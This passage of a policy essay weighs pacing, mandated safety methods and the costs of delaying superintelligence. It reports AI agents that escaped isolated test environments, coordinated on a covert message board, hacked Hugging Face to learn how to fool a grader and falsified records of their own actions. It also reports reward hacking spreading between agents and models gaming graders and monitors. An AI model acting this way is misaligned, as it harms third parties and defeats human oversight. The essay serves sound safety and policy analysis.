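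Amodei's proposal does give the government that power, so it is stronger than a waiting period alone. If the fifth principle required convincing evidence of alignment at each threshold, and nobody could produce it, development would stop there. If it required only that safety measures improve somewhat, the law could let companies build superintelligence without a sufficient alignment method. For a supporter of prohibition, the evidence a company must provide therefore matters more than the length of the waiting period.

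Like method rules, pacing could build the capacity a government would need to enforce a ban. A government that had already slowed companies down once could also do so again more quickly if the evidence got worse. thezvi shares much of Soares's concern about extinction, but defends the word "pace" because many employees would not have signed a letter that said "stop".

### Whether the companies are serving themselves

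Other critics distrust pacing because companies are proposing it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a version of the charge but is much more favorable to regulation. Karpf agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to terrible outcomes, but questions whether the industry should police itself. When Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had faced similar suspicions in June. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had called for a possible pause just days after confidentially filing for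 that share sale, and that skeptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

Some pacing rules could favor the leading companies. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the current order, and a requirement to use 70% of computing power to serve customers is easier to meet for a company that already has many. When rivals agree to develop products more slowly, they may also harm their customers, which is one reason to scrutinize such agreements under competition law. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller competitors would be exempt and might catch up. A waiting period would most restrict whichever company had the best model for AI research.

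Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence about its motives. Delaying its next models and moving senior staff away from capability work put it at a disadvantage if competitors do not follow. Yet its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law, and its other steps are voluntary experiments it can end. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh, so investors don't seem to have expected the proposals to hurt its business much.

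The argument for pacing does not depend on the companies' honesty, though. AI Futures Project, which has no models to sell, wants stricter rules than Anthropic does. Suspicion of the companies is mainly a reason to be careful about who sets the thresholds, chooses the auditors and decides when a wait is over. Amodei partly agrees, and Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A legislature could adopt Anthropic's idea of a speed limit and still set the length of the wait, the exemptions and the penalties without Anthropic.

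## The case for mandating known methods, and how much risk they would remove

Laws on safety practices at AI companies already exist, while every legal limit on AI capability discussed so far is still a proposal. Lawmakers could tighten the existing laws without negotiating a treaty or deciding what level of capability is dangerous. Supporters of mandating safety methods want governments to strengthen these laws first, because companies still omit safeguards they know how to use.

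### Why start with known methods

Mandates for safety methods are easier to pass than capability caps. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier AI developers. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the foundation for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic also supported all three.

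Rules requiring known safety methods also apply to current AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents far short of superintelligence broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that safeguards already in its products would have caught them. A rule that prevented another such incident would be valuable even if it did nothing about superintelligence.

Any later limit will require inspectors with access to AI companies. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' defenses. METR expected that to change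 within months.

The companies gave METR unusual access, including to their models' raw reasoning, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the release of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

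The most ambitious argument for mandating safety methods is that careful use of today's methods could keep AI systems reliable enough to help researchers find better methods. If that works, a mandate could eventually help researchers develop the methods they lack, as well as getting more developers to use existing ones.

Supporters of mandates disagree about how early a government should prescribe particular methods. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

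### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require AI companies to disclose their safety methods, and largely let them choose what those methods are. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its legislative proposal, developers in both states must publish a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards that report the capabilities and risks of each frontier model.

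Illinois's governor signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance. The one prominent exception is that Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party.

The Illinois framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the developer's internal use of its own models, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

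The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the leading developers are much larger.

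The audit is less demanding than it sounds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on the developer's compliance, and much of what a developer must comply with is a framework it wrote itself. A careful company that falls short of an ambitious promise could therefore fail where a careless company passes by keeping a modest one, which might lead companies to promise less.

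The European Union's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must test it, including by trying to provoke bad behavior, and must reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it.

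The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would bring US law closer to aviation regulation. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A qualified third party would test each model for the four risks that Amodei listed. The tester could be a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations.

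| Rule | Disclosure | Tests | Particular methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, system cards | Company largely chooses its own | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Documents and incident reports for regulators | Required, including red-teaming | Mostly left open | Company must reduce systemic risks, and regulators can restrict a model |
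| Anthropic's proposal | The same as California and New York, plus regular risk reports | Required, by an outside party | Security measures | Government can block a release if the risk is unacceptable |

None of these rules makes a developer use a specific alignment method. The three state laws are method rules only in the weak sense that companies must document their practices and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. They would close the adoption gap completely only if publicity alone persuaded every company to adopt the best known methods. The EU law and Anthropic's proposal rely more on results, so they come closer to conditional permission. However, under Anthropic's proposal the company does not have to prove that its model is safe, and the government can block the model only after finding it too dangerous.

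Amodei accepts that even this may not be enough for long. He writes that the most powerful systems may become more like weaponizable nuclear material than airplanes, and that governments would then need more aggressive measures. Anthropic also admits that its ideas for helping society withstand a loss of control over AI are less developed than its plans for biological and cyber risks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

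The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a company not using safeguards it had. It began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent receives software with a known security flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent broke in. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents could install software only through a package server they all shared, called Artifactory.

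Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, and that flaws in the server let them reach the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

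Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for any task. They did not submit the flags because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained them. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help their "peers". The agents eventually ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

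OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on July 7.
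- By July 8, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face lasted until July 13.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems, and it informed Hugging Face the next day.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

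OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and afterwards it tested what those safeguards would have done. When it gave the models the instructions and software its customers get, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

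These results suggest that known measures could have prevented the break-in, but they come from OpenAI, which describes some of the experiments as preliminary and knew what to look for by the time it ran them. METR could not check the results because the two had agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of the investigation. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, because one agent can do the hard part for all the others. A single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, and another agent's successful exploit opened the way for hundreds more.

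The June alert also shows that requiring a monitor is not enough. The security tool worked, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the relevant activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A law could require the same of every developer, which would probably achieve more than requiring the monitor alone.

Existing and proposed laws are poorly suited to the incident. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking, so the power to block releases in Anthropic's June proposal would not have applied. Amodei's November plan would also cover training and internal use. Illinois's law would require a company to report incidents quickly and describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but the company would still decide which safeguards to run during a test.

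Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* thought the investigation made a case for legislation. One objected that OpenAI could redact the findings and refuse access next time, and suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators after sufficiently serious incidents, as happens after plane crashes. METR has itself called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

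### A cheap fix for teams of agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied why this happens and how to correct it. In one experiment, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs.

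A single agent usually gave safety more weight than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished system on real data and, when they found that it was missing patients, less likely to fix it. These differences in behavior statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

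In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting it, with permission to change anyone's code. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 32 percentage points above an ordinary team's, and slightly above a single agent's. Making one programmer responsible without the specification added 26 points on average but was less consistent across models, and the specification alone added 15. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

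A regulator could easily require a safety lead and a specification. But if lawmakers had written a rule for AI teams a year before the study, they might well have required peer review, which is standard among human programmers but did little in the study. A rule that requires companies to match a single agent's safety results, and lets them choose how, would be less likely to lock in a poor method.

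The remedy can also only restore the behavior of a single agent, so it can't fix a model that behaves badly alone. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. In a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender, the remedy closed most of the gap for four of the five models.

### Misbehavior that known methods only reduce

Better monitoring might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the tendency to cheat that led to it. OpenAI found that the models involved had cheated more as training went on, partly because the training sometimes rewarded it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but that this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, still occurs in every current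 frontier model.

Detecting one agent's cheating may not stop others from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

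Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. That rate was much lower than when cheats were accepted, but far higher than among agents working alone.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record showed that the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

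One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If Anthropic's training explains this, part of the apparent gap in knowledge is a gap in adoption, which other developers could close by copying Anthropic. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody yet knows which part of the training a law should require.

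A deeper problem is that a model might behave well only because it expects good behavior to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The researchers further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

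A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the experiment does not show how often a finished product would do the same. But it helps explain why ordinary safety training might fail. Developers usually correct a bad habit by training the model on more examples where the habit gets a low score, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward never gets the low score.

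The same problem affects laws that require testing. A model that treats the test as another grader could pass every required test and still behave badly once it believes nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognized the test when the grader's preference was stated openly, and chose the answer that would look good. They avoided this by using training to change what the models believed. Regulators could adopt this technique, but it would require access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely get.

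### How far companies are from best practice

Comparing companies gives some idea of how much would change if all of them followed best practice. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Area | Best grade | Worst grade | Companies with an F |
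|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | D- | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | F | 2 |
| Current harms | B- | F | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | 6 |

If a law brought every company up to the best grade in each area, most would improve a great deal. But in existential safety, which concerns catastrophes such as losing control of AI, they would all still have a D+. This is roughly what one would expect if the adoption gap were large for ordinary harms and the knowledge gap were large for superintelligence.

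Grades measure companies' conduct, though, and are weak evidence of how much risk that conduct removes. A D+ could mean that nobody knows what to do, or that no company has tried hard enough. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and that several of its reviewers are well known for sharing its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalized companies that publish their models' weights.

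The index also contains some evidence about the effect of laws. As deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Over the same period, four of them weakened or dropped voluntary promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Legal deadlines seem to have worked better than promises, at least in getting companies to publish frameworks. But some of the new frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, and Mistral, the only EU-based company in the index, came last.

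### Applying this evidence to stronger systems

For the AI systems of 2026, the gap between the safety methods that are known and those in use looks large. Known measures might have prevented the most serious incident so far, and a simple change in how agents share responsibility fixed a serious failure in AI teams. But the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that requiring known methods would remove a similar share of the risk from superintelligence.

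The safeguards that might have stopped the Hugging Face attack depend on the agents' limitations. A chain-of-thought monitor can catch agents that describe their plans openly, as these did. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. They were trying to fool an automated grader and seldom tried to hide from people. A more capable system that wanted to deceive its developers might keep its plans out of its written reasoning, or attack the monitor first. The agents had already broken out of their isolated environments through flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

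Trends in weaker models also may not hold for stronger ones. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender, at only 3 points. A company that tested it only on the recommender would have concluded that its teams were nearly as safe as single agents.

In other ways, the studies probably overstate how often ordinary users would see bad behavior. Vaid deliberately gave agents a faulty test, and Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately gave them conflicting goals. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym were an accident, but they also pushed agents toward cheating. None of this work shows that a sufficient method is out of reach. Developers may find ways to train models that do not seek reward, and Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments is a reason for some hope. The evidence justifies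 rules for current systems, but a legislature can't use it to estimate how large the knowledge gap will be for superintelligence.

### Whether AI can find the missing methods

If today's methods cannot control superintelligence, the AI systems they can control might find better methods. OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human. It disbanded the team in May 2024, but many people at AI companies still hope to solve alignment this way.

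Supporters argue that checking research is usually easier than producing it, so a few people could supervise many AIs doing research. Much alignment work also consists of experiments with measurable results. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version of their sepsis experiment about 30 times and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript for signs that agents were avoiding responsibility, which would have taken people far longer. Companies are already automating capabilities research, and safety researchers would fall further behind if they refused to automate their own work.

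Critics reply that the most important results are the hardest to check. People can verify that a monitor catches cheating in today's models, but they cannot verify that a method will control a superintelligence until someone builds one, and by then an error could be fatal. Until then, an AI doing research that has learned to please its grader would have a reason to produce work that looks convincing even if it is wrong. Højmark and colleagues' results make this a realistic concern. MIRI adds that a system capable enough to solve alignment might already be too dangerous to use.

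METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis because its small team could not have read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. Most of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found its AI analysts often unreliable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no sign that either was deliberately hiding anything, but its researchers had to notice the mistake themselves.

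In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk under a mandate depends on who is right in this dispute. With superintelligence three years away and an 8% yearly chance of finding a sufficient method, that risk was about 12%. If AI assistance tripled the yearly chance to 24%, the risk would fall to about 7%, as low as under a reliable ten-year cap in the basic case. But if a third of the methods found this way only appeared to work, and developers could not tell, the risk would be almost 10%, and higher if false confidence made them build sooner.

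Mandating safety methods could make the optimistic outcome more likely. A law could require developers to check AI-written safety research with a model from a different company, and to have people repeat the most important experiments. Regulators could plant errors in such research and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers missed many of them, developers would have little reason to trust those reviewers to check a claim that superintelligence is safe.

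## The case against restraining development, and what delay would cost

The responses so far all rest on the assumption that superintelligence would be dangerous enough to justify restricting AI companies. Some opponents of limits reject that assumption. Others accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but think restrictions would do more harm than they prevent, mainly because people would die waiting for medicine that more capable AI could produce.

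### Whether the danger is speculative

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. More observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about the risk of nuclear war in the same way.

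Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful mainly because organizations don't give a machine important decisions until it has done well at minor ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it steals them or ignores traffic laws on the way. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A more cunning system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

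The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against this argument. The agents got out during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important, and OpenAI did not stop despite early warnings. But the damage was small, and OpenAI eventually paused and repaired its systems, which is roughly the correction that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

Slow adoption also protects people less than it might seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. An AI system acting against its developer would not need to wait either.

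In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will lead to one. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need people for the hard-to-specify work between tasks. But Narayanan also writes that human control could break down at full recursive self-improvement, and that this closed loop is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Amodei's proposed speed limit has the same target, so people who disagree about superintelligence could still support a similar rule.

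Other skeptics doubt that the loop would run away even if companies closed it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a model in which the outcome depends on how quickly researchers find ways to do more AI research in parallel. If this happens too slowly, automation makes AI capabilities grow faster, but the growth doesn't accelerate indefinitely. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, including the claims that adoption will be slow, that progress faces strict speed limits and that people can control AI without aligning it.

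### Building defenses instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defenses to work against misaligned AI as well as human attackers.

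Some critics of restraining AI development oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licenses for building it or bans on publishing model weights. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so a government would need increasingly intrusive powers to enforce such limits. These critics cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

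Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on principle, that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of AI risk are guesses without a sound basis. A lawmaker who took the invented numbers in the worked example for real estimates would be relying on just such guesses.

Resilience is strongest where defenders can fail, learn and try again, which is how computer security improved after the first internet worms. It offers much less protection against extinction, which is what supporters of prohibition are worried about. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open model releases because they spread power and help defenders, but they concede that these releases might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but open releases would be hard to reverse because nobody can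 recall published weights.

Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's other proposals, such as early warning systems and incident reporting, would help under either view of AI, but governments have done little about them. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this on the federal government being bad at ordinary policymaking, which makes dramatic action against a few companies look easier.

They also give a reason to worry about regulatory capture that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, unlike David Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan. Licensing reduces competition even if the companies asking for it are sincere. With less competition, many products can end up depending on the same few models, so one flaw can expose them all.

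### The Institute for Progress on pacing

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) assessed three claims behind the employees' letter on pacing. It found the most support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect this by 2028, and a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do over 99% of research tasks by 2032. But IFP found little evidence that partial automation had already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent change. In September, Amodei reported a drastic acceleration.

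The second claim is that automated research would be dangerous, which IFP considers plausible but hard to measure. Attackers could gain new abilities before anyone builds defenses, and models could improve faster than the systems meant to control them. A company might also keep far better models for itself than it sells to the public.

IFP thinks that whether pacing is the right response depends on what "pacing" means. It proposes an "if-then" version, in which analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, new applications or serving customers. IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

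Its 23 recommendations prepare for that possibility. They are meant to be worth adopting even if the danger never appears, and to avoid holding back careful companies or the use of existing AI.

| Area | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies share data on automated research, and Congress requires incident reports |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department |
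| Risk guidelines | 1 | CAISI drafts thresholds and plans for moving resources |
| Verification technology | 6 | Prize competitions, hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data center |
| Resilience | 2 | Better cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| The US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chip exports, and enough electricity for data centers |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China on joint guidelines |

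None of these would slow American AI development now, and more electricity might speed it up. But the verification work would build much of what a government needs to enforce a cap. The weak point of IFP's plan is its trigger, because crossing a threshold leads the government to consider moving resources but does not require it to act. In IFP's worst case, large jumps in capability would arrive every week or even every day, leaving the government very little time to decide.

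### What a year of delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. On this view, it can make sense to delay development to make it safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon, but not to delay it indefinitely.

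Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

The more realistic choice is when to build it. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. In Bostrom's model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

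yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The right side of the formula is the loss from waiting. A death during the delay counts only if the person would have survived the launch, so the formula multiplies *m*₀ by (1 − *P*). Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. The last term is tiny because *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.

In the worked example, *P* is 15% with known methods, so the risk has to fall by about 2.1 percentage points a year to justify waiting. An 8% chance of finding a method that removes 14 points lowers the expected risk by only about 1.1 points. Under Bostrom's model, developers should therefore build superintelligence immediately.

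In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay depends most on how quickly the risk of catastrophe falls. If the risk starts at 80%, the best delay is about 14 years when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but only 4.6 years when it removes half, because the risk soon becomes small. If research achieves nothing, it is best to go ahead at once, even at 80%. Delays of several decades are best only when catastrophe is almost certain and progress is very slow. For example, the best delay is about 35 years for a 99% risk that shrinks by 1% a year.

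Bostrom then supposes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be superintelligent and before they release it at scale. In one version, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. In his model, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years and starts when developers have such a system. Often it is also better to reach that stage sooner. AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late in development, but it does not want companies to hurry there.

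These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to 33%. In the timing model, a 15% risk that shrank by a tenth each year would then justify about eight years' delay instead of none. Discounting matters too. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and research makes no progress, then at a 50% risk the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the best choice is to build it immediately.

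Someone who is old or seriously ill has more to lose from delay than a healthy 20-year-old, so a policy that prioritized the worst-off would usually favor faster development.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent" and counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for doing so. A critic on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison as vague support for going faster, regardless of its caveats. Those caveats are substantial, since Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and says that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

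### Background risk and future generations

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, accepts the basic comparison but reaches a different answer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is much too high.

Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years. Bostrom's own 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the population a year. Fewer than one person in 40 dies each year, even though people have an average of 40 years left to live, because most of today's population is young and will die decades from now. The death rate would rise as those people aged, so Bostrom's figure becomes more reasonable the longer the delay.

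Carlsmith also considers the risk of delay to humanity as a whole. Every year without superintelligence exposes civilization to other existential threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts their combined risk at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both this danger and ordinary death, delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve that for at least a few years.

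The best delay depends heavily on the rate. The table shows the best delay for each rate in the same model, assuming that research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year. The figures for humanity as a whole also assume that safe superintelligence would end other existential risks.

| Starting AI risk | People now alive, 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | People now alive, 0.75% a year (Carlsmith) | Humanity as a whole, 0.1% a year (Carlsmith) |
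|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 16 years |
| 15% | None | 9 years | 26 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years | 42 years |
| Remaining risk at which to go ahead | 19% | 6% | 0.9% |

The longest delays in the middle column are somewhat overstated, because the death rate would rise. Those in the last column depend on decades of steady progress on alignment, which Carlsmith does not expect. Still, the more weight someone gives to future people, the longer the delay they should accept and the lower the risk they should insist on.

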